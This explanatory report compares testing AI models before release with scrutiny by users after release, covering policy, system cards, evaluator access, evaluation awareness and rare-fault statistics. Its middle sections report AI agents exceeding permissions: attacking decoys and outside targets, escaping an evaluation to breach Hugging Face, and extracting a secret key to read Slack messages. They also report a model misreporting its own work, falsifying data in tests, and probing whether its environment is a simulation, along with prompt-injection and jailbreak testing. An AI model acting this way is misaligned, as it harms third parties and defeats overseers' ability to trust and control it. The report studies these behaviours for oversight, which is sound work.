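# Testing AI models before release and scrutiny by users after release

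## What is being compared when testing before release is set against scrutiny after it?

Pre-release evaluation is any test of an AI model done before anyone other than the developer and its chosen testers can use it. Post-release scrutiny is the examination of a released model by users, researchers, journalists, firms or public bodies who did not build it. Both find faults, which are properties of a model, or of the system around it, that cause harm or differ from what the developer claims. For example, a chatbot has a fault if it helps someone break into a hospital's network or handles Polish worse than its developer advertised.

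Lawmakers are now considering how much weight each should carry. In September 2026, US senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Three months earlier, the president had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order provides for a voluntary scheme of early government access to some models, and under its terms nothing in that scheme authorises a mandatory licence. Much of the disagreement is about whether outsiders with access to a released model would find and fix the problems a test would have caught.

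### Models, products and weights

A developer trains a model by running large amounts of text, images or other data through a program. This process sets billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the program turns an input into an output. The models discussed here are general-purpose ones, which can write a poem, debug software or answer a medical question. That breadth makes them harder to test than a car brake, which has a known purpose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone assessing a general-purpose model has to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuses as well as intended uses, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

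People seldom use an AI model on its own. ChatGPT is a product, and GPT-4o is one of the models that have run inside it. The product adds an interface, filters, perhaps a memory of earlier conversations, and a system prompt (standing instructions that the provider puts before every conversation). *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright, gives the example of DreamStudio, a website for making pictures. DreamStudio is an interface to a service that Stability AI hosts. The service contains the image model Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI also offers for anyone to download. Two people, one testing the website and the other the download, may be working with the same weights and still get different results, because a filter on the website does not affect the downloaded copy.

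Both the model and the system prompt can contain faults, and developers can change either to make repairs. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff first changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night, then on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

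OpenAI could do this because GPT-4o was a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can change or withdraw it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run, alter and keep it. Its developer can publish a better version but cannot recall the copies. Models can also be open to different degrees. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) reserves "fully open" for models whose code, weights, training data and documentation are all published, and puts models with downloadable weights but some other parts withheld in a separate category. The difference matters to outsiders who want to know why a model goes wrong, because the reason may lie in data that only the developer has.

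A downstream user is a person or organisation that uses a released model or builds a product on it. A parent using a model on a phone and a hospital that builds a triage assistant on another company's model are both downstream users, but they have very different chances of noticing a fault.

### Release comes in steps

AI models usually become available in stages, so no single moment separates "before release" from "after release". *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, in which greater openness makes a system easier for outsiders to audit but its risks harder for anyone to control. This comparison uses slightly different stages: internal use, chosen testers, limited release, general access and published weights. Developers skip stages, and many never publish weights.

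During internal use, only the developer's staff can examine the model, but they can examine everything about it. Internal use goes beyond laboratory testing because staff give the model real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using a model built for very long tasks saw unwanted behaviour that the company's evaluations had missed, and paused access while they wrote new tests and added safeguards.

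The developer also picks outsiders to test the model, including security firms, academic specialists and government institutes. Much of their work is red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Their access depends on the arrangement. Under the scheme in Executive Order 14409, a developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model, with confidentiality terms attached. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes more access for independent evaluators, who would get the developer's unredacted risk report, its most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions, and would publish a review. Outside testers are few, but they can often examine a model more deeply than its many users can after release, because ordinary users get no comparable access and mostly see what the product shows them.

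In a limited release, a developer first gives a restricted group access to a model, then widens access if no serious problems appear. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied possible harms between releases. These restrictions can fail. Solaiman reports that Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

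The line between testing and limited release is blurry, and companies decide for themselves where to draw it. OpenAI's checks "before deployment" include a trial in which the company gives the new model to a small number of ordinary users and compares their reactions. Those users are outside the company, were not chosen for their skill as testers, and can be harmed. Under the definitions used here, the trial is a limited release, so any fault it reveals counts as found through release.

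With general access, anyone with an account can examine a hosted model to a limited extent. Users can ask questions and read the answers in a chat window. Programmers who use the software interface (API) can run thousands of questions and sometimes retrain the model slightly. The provider watches for suspicious activity and can limit or cut off a user.

Once a provider publishes a model's weights, it can no longer see how people use their copies or shut those copies off. Researchers can study the model's internals and retrain it, and anyone who wants to remove its safeguards can do so. But Solaiman (2025) argued in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* that a model can be available without being accessible, because people who lack computing power, skills or a usable interface can do little with a file of weights. Far fewer people may be able to inspect an open-weight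 model than to chat with a hosted one.

Developers also monitor their own hosted models after release, through usage records and complaints. This monitoring is valuable, but it isn't post-release scrutiny as defined above, because the people doing it built the model. When a developer catches a fault in its own logs, that shows its monitoring works, but it is weaker evidence that scrutiny by outsiders works.

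### What "substitute" commits a person to

Anyone who says that scrutiny after release can replace evaluation before it is making three claims, but people often argue for one and assume the other two.

1. Users and other outsiders find the same faults that tests would have found.
2. They find them soon enough, before the harm is grave or past undoing.
3. What they find leads to a repair.

In a hypothetical case, a model gives the correct children's dose of paracetamol when a parent asks in English, but an adult dose when a parent asks in Tamil.

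Thousands of Tamil-speaking users might see the adult dose given for a child without noticing the error, because someone who has to ask for the dose can't tell a wrong one from a right one. A pharmacist would notice, but only if one happened to ask the question. If a pharmacist does so three months after release, outsiders have found the fault, but too late for any child who took the dose in the meantime. If she notices on the first day but writes to a support address that nobody reads, the model will keep giving out the adult dose even though her finding was correct and early.

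Community correction is the whole sequence in which outsiders find a fault, report it and see it repaired, either by the developer or by themselves. It is only as effective as its weakest step. Speed does not help if nobody recognises the fault, and finding a fault does not help the next parent if the developer ignores the finding. Community correction can therefore replace pre-release evaluation only if all three claims hold for the kind of fault in question.

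A long list of faults that users have found is a good reason to have scrutiny as well as tests. It does not show that tests are unnecessary, because the list may consist of faults that no test would have caught. Showing that would require evidence that users also catch the faults that tests catch.

Pre-release evaluation can also find problems that go unfixed, since it protects people only if someone with the power to hold the model back acts on the results. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, some of its expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the other results looked good.

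### Who holds which position

Advocates of clearance before release want to give the government that power. The most prominent of them is Dario Amodei, who was chief executive of the AI company Anthropic when he published *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He compared the most capable models to aircraft and argued that they should go through technical testing and auditing, and that the government should block or reverse their release if they fall short. A qualified third party would test for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

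Children's medicine is not on that list. An evaluator following Amodei's scheme would have no reason to ask about paracetamol in Tamil, and the model would pass. Whether anyone caught the fault before release would depend on whether the developer's own tests included Tamil. Much of the public argument about clearance concerns a narrow range of catastrophic faults, while much of the argument for learning from users concerns all the others, so the two sides can talk past each other.

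Anthropic's framework is also less strict than the comparison with aircraft suggests. It asks for a way to "block or deter" dangerous deployments and lets lawmakers choose among remedies. These include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects a violation, and, in extreme cases, an order restricting the use of models already released. Under one option, the agency could act only by going to court. Developers would not need a licence for each release. *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, in The Business Times, reports that a draft bill Anthropic later took to lawmakers would allow blocking only if there were an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than US$1 billion in damage.

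Some proposals are stricter. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes "approval regulation", in which a government must approve a product before it is developed, produced or marketed, much as US agencies do with aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants. Developers would have to argue that a model is safe before they started to build it. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, also argues that a check at release comes too late, since someone could steal a dangerous model from its developer before then. OpenAI has proposed a weaker version. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that OpenAI's evaluator, unlike the one in Anthropic's proposal, cannot stop a deployment.

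OpenAI is closely associated with "iterative deployment," its term for releasing systems gradually and learning from what happens. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the reasoning. OpenAI once expected AI to reach human-level ability in a sudden jump, and it writes that in such a world, safety lessons come from treating today's systems with great caution. It now expects a continuous series of more useful systems. If that is right, each system is the best available source of lessons about the next, society gets time to adapt, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." The argument depends on continuity, because experience with one system would be a poor guide to a far more dangerous successor. OpenAI partly allows for this, and says that it may confine riskier models to trusted users or constrained settings.

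Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to the post. He accused the company of rewriting its own history and argued that the post tilted OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI had offered GPT-2 as its example of the old, cautious approach, but it released the model in four sizes over nine months, with research in between, which looks a lot like iterative deployment.

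A pharmacist's complaint about the doses a model gives in Tamil is the kind of complaint iterative deployment should pick up, provided it reaches someone who can distinguish it from routine ones. The principle does not determine how many families may follow the advice before the problem is caught.

Supporters of open release would hand over the entire model. Solaiman names EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, and BigScience, a community of more than 1,000 researchers that built the language model BLOOM in the open, as the most prominent groups founded on openness. Supporters argue partly that closed models leave power with the few companies rich enough to train one. They also expect outsiders to find faults in open models, just as volunteers find vulnerabilities in open-source software because they can read the code (the argument from many eyes). Solaiman mentions that precedent,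 but warns that people seldom apply its lessons directly to AI because the two technologies work so differently. With open weights, a group of Tamil-speaking doctors could find the dosing fault, retrain the model and publish a corrected version without asking anyone's permission, but every clinic already running the old copy would then have to hear about it and switch.

Few people defend any of these in pure form. Amodei's regulator could reverse a release as well as prevent one, and US drug approval, a popular model for clearance, includes safety monitoring after drugs go on sale. By July 2026 OpenAI was calling pre-deployment evaluations "essential" and asking for them to be combined with limited, monitored deployment and the ability to pause or roll back. Seger and colleagues advised against unrestricted release of the most capable models and proposed staged release instead. In *AI Systems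 as Digital Public Goods* (2026), one interviewee, a technical developer, wanted to publish research papers first, then offer hosted access, then release the weights. On this view, tests and scrutiny come in sequence. The developer of the health model would test it in every language for which it has reviewers, give it to a few hospitals with Tamil-speaking pharmacists, fix what they report, and add the failed question to the tests for the next model.

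The sequence leaves open who decides that a model may move to the next step. OpenAI makes that decision for its own models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes sorting access by the user's purpose, would leave the decision to regulators. A limited release that the developer can widen at will is a different safeguard from one that needs someone else's approval to widen, even if the tests and the first users are the same.

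## What does testing before release find, and what holds it back?

Before releasing a model, a developer picks the risks to test for, measures the model's capabilities, attacks its safeguards, watches how it behaves in staged situations, and then decides whether to release it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such evaluation at length (a system card is the safety report that a developer publishes alongside a model). The testers found serious problems, and OpenAI released the model anyway, on 3 September 2026, with stronger safeguards around it. Less than four weeks later, the company shelved that model's successor.

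### From a list of risks to a decision

Developers can't test for everything, so they start with a list of risks. OpenAI's list of severe risks covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI sets two levels of danger for these risks, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

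OpenAI turns these definitions into scores. For virology it uses 322 questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1% on them, and OpenAI set its warning line at 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. GPT-6 Astra scored about 56%. It passed the warning line on three of four such tests, so OpenAI treated it as High in biology. The model fell short on all four tests of Critical ability, but OpenAI acknowledges that it had trouble setting thresholds for most of those, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

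Tests before release also cover ordinary faults. OpenAI took conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged factual errors by earlier models and checked whether Astra repeated them. Astra did so significantly less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test depended on users' reports about released models, so scrutiny after release supplied material for testing a later model before its release.

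Once the risks are chosen, testers try to draw out everything the model can do, which evaluators call elicitation. A model that declines to answer a question about pathogens gets no credit, so refusals make it look less capable than it is. On a 60-question quiz about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% warning line. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, above the line. OpenAI uses the higher score out of caution. SecureBio had the same problem when it compared GPT-5.5 with older models, two of which refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some sets.

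A cleaner method is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. Testers also give the model tools, time and repeated attempts. In one trial, OpenAI's security experts had Astra attack a widely used web browser in a laboratory, but could not offer it any ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the browser's protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. If the trial had ended after a day, it would have been recorded as a failure. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because more time, better prompting or further training might reveal greater capabilities.

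Scores can also be too high. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a public set of known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspects that the model's training data included some of them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor. On a protein test that OpenAI is now retiring, some interim versions of the model used a variable name that the test's designers had left visible to work out how many right answers to expect.

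OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards with jailbreaks written by automated attackers. Half of the jailbreaks came from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training, so the model could not pass just because it had been trained against the same tricks. Gray Swan, a firm that makes red-teaming tools, tested whether instructions hidden in material such as a web page could make the model act against its user. It estimates that at least one attack in 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure for 15 attempts is more informative than the figure for one because real attackers don't stop after one try.

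Testers also check how a model behaves when it is working on a task and nobody is attacking it. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking exercises and placed an easier target nearby as a decoy, which they had no permission to touch. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, and a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, supports that warning. AISI simulated a hard security exercise in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. That two similar tests of the same model gave such different results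 is a strong argument for having more than one tester.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and compared how Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have handled them. Its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, a user had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

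After testing, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. Much of the published case for releasing Astra is that it behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is useful, but a model can do better than its predecessor on nearly every test and still not be safe enough, especially when earlier models had just taken part in a serious breach.

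### What only this stage allows

Users of a hosted model cannot do some of this work. A helpful-only version would be dangerous to hand out, so only the developer and its chosen testers examine it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that a version of that model without safeguards outperformed every model SecureBio had tested at getting round the screening of DNA orders, although its approach would be inconvenient for a criminal to carry out. People using the public version would have run into refusals and learned much less about this ability. Outsiders, including criminals, could run the same test on an open-weight model.

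Testing before release also gives developers time to act on what they find. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that after several days of internal tests it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened its controls in the nearly four weeks between the announcement and the release. When Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, OpenAI reported them to the software's maintainers. If outsiders had discovered this ability after release, some of them might have used the flaws before the maintainers knew about them.

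The greatest advantage of testing before release is that the developer can still cancel the release. No one else has built a product on the model yet, and there are no public copies to recall.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation on 28 September, based partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Pearl (2026), relaying that report in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, writes that the model had become less reliable at telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It had also become more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

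Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also better at complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before the job is done. Jain presented this as a trade-off. An agent has to work past some obstacles to be useful, but one that tries to get around every obstacle will eventually get around one that was there for a reason. When OpenAI announced the decision, it had not established whether training against laziness caused the overreach. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

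Users would probably have found some of these faults. A person whose agent sends an email or deletes a folder without asking will often notice, though only afterwards. An agent that misreports its own work is harder to catch, because the user relies on that report to know what happened. Someone would have to check the work independently, and people use agents largely to avoid doing that. Before release, OpenAI's testers could compare the model's account with a record of its actions.

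The case has limits as evidence. The public account comes from OpenAI through one newspaper and includes no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short of the required standard or whether another developer would have released it. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure after a summer of incidents with its agents, and it is unclear whether it would have made the same decision without that pressure.

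Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the base model for later versions of GPT-6. The company plans to look for the root cause of the deceptive behaviour and then train with rewards for the correct behaviour. Such training makes the next round of testing harder to interpret, because a model may learn to behave well only in the situations it has practised. OpenAI dealt with this problem with Astra by building some of its conduct tests after training had finished.

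### Four business days

Outside testers usually get access to a model late and for only a short time. Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard written by members of the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to AEF-1, these evaluations often need at least 20 business days. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes SecureBio's disclosure under the standard for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had agreed to five business days, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but it got "4 business days (6 calendar days)".

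Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra. AISI could not complete some of its planned tests of how easily overseers can monitor the model when it works as an agent. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

Four days of testing can still be useful. In that time, SecureBio recorded the highest virology scores it had ever seen, which was enough to show that the model was strong in that field. The shortage of time matters more when testers find nothing, because they can't tell whether the model lacks an ability or they needed more time to draw it out. The browser attack alone took Astra 41 hours of work.

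Testers need good access as well as time. Developers can limit how many requests a tester sends per minute, and a tester with a low limit cannot run enough trials to see rare behaviour. Apollo had fast access for two of its three days, and in 10,000 runs of one staged task it caught Astra falsifying data 17 times. It would probably have seen no falsification in a hundred runs. Testers also want to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Apollo could read Astra's but not GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for part of its comparison.

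Evaluators accept such terms because one who turns down four days of testing may get none. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio has published the rules it follows to stay independent under these conditions. It accepts no funding that depends on the results, chooses its own methods, and keeps some test questions private so that developers cannot train a model on them. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information from a report, but not unfavourable findings. These rules protect the integrity of SecureBio's reports, but they don't give it more time to test.

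Evaluators can have conflicts of interest even when AI companies don't pay them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent nonprofit evaluator, takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their models. It has disclosed that this free use, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to keep relations "cordial". It also shares a building with staff from AI companies, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with such staff. NPR found a more conventional conflict at Accenture, a consulting firm that evaluates Anthropic from the inside and also helps promote Anthropic's products to businesses.

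The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before AI, doubts that it could easily find staff with no ties to the industry, since most people with the necessary expertise will have dealt with the companies at some point. He is probably right, which makes disclosure of the kind METR offers more realistic than a ban on all ties. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, treats outside assessment in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) as a supplement to the companies' own, for use "where appropriate". Governments are also working on common methods, and AISI (2026) reports that an international network it belongs to has completed its first guidance on best practice for third-party evaluators.

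### When the model suspects a test

More days of testing would not solve every problem, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Testers measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by reading the chain of thought for remarks about being tested. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's runs at the high setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model showed so much evaluation awareness and the testing time was so short.

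OpenAI got lower figures for test awareness by making its test more lifelike. In the replay of staff coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then excluded every case in which either model had voiced suspicion, and Astra still drew about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is useful, but it cannot account for unwritten suspicions, and all the published figures cover only awareness that a model put into words.

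A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse than it otherwise would, as well as better. In AISI's simulated security exercise, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out errors in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only because it had worked out that they weren't real, the 60 bad runs are weaker evidence of how it would act in the world. But AISI adds that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had decided that parts of a real environment were simulated, and then acted outside their limits. A model that excuses its actions because it believes nothing is real will sometimes be wrong, and AISI was running further experiments to find out how much the belief affects behaviour.

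Researchers disagree about how much this weakens the method. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to show that test results hold in settings the testers didn't try. But he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some distant goal. The two views are compatible, because testers may have learned a good deal about today's models from a method that is becoming less reliable for the next ones.

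An advantage of scrutiny after release is that people are using the model for real work, so nothing has to be simulated. The sycophancy in GPT-4o is the best-known fault that got through testing before release. But a model can also mistake real use for a test, and users usually cannot read the reasoning that would reveal the mistake.

### Is release the right line?

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that a powerful model can endanger people who have never used it while it is still inside the company. METR lists theft (which also worries the Centre for Future Generations), secret misuse by employees, and a model that pursues goals nobody gave it, during training or in internal use. A test just before release comes too late for any of these. Testing before sale makes sense for a car or a toy, where the main risk is to the buyer,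 but METR compares powerful models to dangerous pathogens, which researchers must keep secure from the start.

Testing a model can harm the public even if the model is never released. The clearest example so far came in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to download. They broke into accounts and gained access to the company's systems. OpenAI had not released the agents, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. Engadget lists other break-ins by OpenAI's agents, including at Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum.

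This objection weakens the case for post-release scrutiny more than the case for testing. If the release date is too late for the developer's tests, it is also too late for users, who cannot examine a model they don't know exists. METR calls pre-release tests likely necessary but insufficient. It wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely, forecast what the next model will be able to do, secure the weights, and monitor internal use. It also asks for more openness about unreleased models and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

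OpenAI has adopted several of these measures since the breach. Astra had to pass behavioral tests before staff could use it, and the company restricted its first internal use. OpenAI also encrypted the stored model and added monitors for all of its tool use, with humans on call to halt that use. The decoy test was also a response to the breach. Testers have also changed their methods. AISI used other AI models to simulate the internet, so that Astra had nothing real to attack, and the security firm Irregular tested it with no connection to the public internet.

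Containment can also fail. In September, another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped that training run and, as Digital Trends reports, paused training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reported that new software was meant to flag odd behaviour by agents within 15 minutes, but an agent can do a lot in that time. It also reported that training on the most advanced models was still on hold when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

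### Who requires any of this?

Very few rules require developers to test before release, and even fewer let anyone else act on the results. The US has a framework for testing advanced models before release to see whether they can carry out cyberattacks. The White House completed it by the August 2026 deadline set in the June executive order. Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that developers choose whether to take part.

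The next step, also voluntary, was an accord that President Trump presented in late September, signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. This wording allows a company to use only an auditor, who can check that the company follows its own procedures without testing any models.

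Anthropic has gone further by inviting evaluators in. It announced in mid-September that evaluators from Accenture will have access much like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has expressed interest in a similar arrangement. Embedding evaluators could end the four-day rush, since they would be there while the model is being developed. It does less to make them independent, particularly when their firm also earns money from promoting the developer's products.

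NPR reports that the EU's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers use outside evaluators. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to use independent external evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. NPR also says that no law anywhere both mandates third-party evaluation and specifies how extensive it must be. Illinois's audit law for AI developers would be an exception if an audit counts as an evaluation.

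Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June and has since asked for a temporary court order against new models without independent checks. Reports differ on whether the order would cover training or only deployment. The difference matters because an order limited to deployment would not have prevented the breach of Hugging Face.

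## How rare a fault can a test or a limited release catch?

Even if the law required independent checks of every new model, evaluators would see only a tiny sample of its behavior after release. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while released models answer billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that, because of this difference in scale, tests can miss a fault even when their queries are just like the ones users send.

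### What a clean result allows

Suppose a model fails on a share p of queries, and testers try n queries picked independently from the same mix that users send. Each query passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the testers see no failures, they can ask how large p could be before a clean result became surprising. The usual cut-off for "surprising" is a 5% chance, so they solve

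(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n independent trials with no failure, is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three.

If 3,000 tests find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. A model that failed that often would fail a million times in a billion uses. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but testers can't tell from this result alone.

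A fault that occurs once in a million queries has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in those 3,000 tests, but users would run into it about 1,000 times in a billion queries. Testers would need three million queries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The table gives the chance that a fault occurs at least once in samples of three sizes, assuming that the queries resemble real use.

| Fault occurs once in | 3,000 tests | 1 million tests | 30 million uses | Expected failures in a billion uses |
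|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 3% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 0.3% | 63% | nearly 100% | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 0.03% | 10% | 95% | 100 |
| 100 million | 0.003% | 1% | 26% | 10 |

When a developer reports that a model never did something, readers need to know how many times it had the chance. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested what the model did after an automatic reviewer blocked one of its actions. Astra could stop, look for a safer alternative, retry a similar command, or exploit a weak configuration to get around the reviewer. OpenAI announced that Astra never tried to get around the reviewer, but the text of the announcement doesn't give the number of trials. Zero failures in 300 trials would be compatible with a failure rate of 1%, and zero in 30,000 with a rate of 0.01%. If an agent were blocked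 10,000 times a day, it would try to get around the reviewer about 100 times a day at the first rate and about once a day at the second.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers ask 30 questions 100 times each, they get 3,000 answers but learn little about how the model responds to the other questions users ask.

These limits apply to testers who draw queries at random, but red teams search for faults deliberately. If red teamers can write prompts that make a one-in-a-million fault a thousand times more likely, 3,000 attempts will expose it about 95% of the time. Testing can therefore catch rarer faults than the rule of three suggests, at least if somebody has thought of them. However, the developer can't learn from a deliberate search how often the fault will occur in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues add that a search can turn up failures too contrived for any user to trigger,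 and can miss real ones if it explores the wrong kind of input.

### Learning from near misses

Testers lose information if they record only whether each answer passed or failed. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 different requests for help making a poison. It might refuse some every time but comply with others once in 10,000 tries. A query's elicitation probability, as Jones and colleagues call it, is the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour in response. Testers can estimate it by repeating the query many times. If they care about whether the model replies with one specific sentence, they can calculate that sentence's probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

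In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The method forecasts how high those will get as the number of queries grows. It starts by giving each query a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, and it spreads out tiny probabilities that would otherwise be crowded together near zero. The next step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the worst flood in a century. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of that share falls along a nearly straight line among the highest scores:

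log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and then extend it. Among n queries, the worst should have roughly the score that only one query in n exceeds. Replacing S(ψ) with 1/n gives −log n = aψ + b, and therefore

ψ = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints this last step with a minus sign in front of b, which appears to be a mistake. The score can be turned back into a probability using −log p = e^(−ψ). Because the line is straight, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

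For example, say the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. Then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Taking off another third gives 6.1 at 10,000 queries, a probability of about 0.2%, and another third off gives 4.1 at 100,000 queries, or about 1.7%. A real forecast would use ten points instead of two. With the sign as printed, the same line would give 99% at 10,000 queries, so anyone who wants to use the formula would need to derive it again from the line.

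Testers who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have recorded no failures. But the forecast is that among 100,000 queries, at least one will produce the dangerous answer about once in 60 attempts. Someone who found that query and repeated it 100 times would have about an 81% chance of getting the dangerous answer at least once.

### How good the forecasts are

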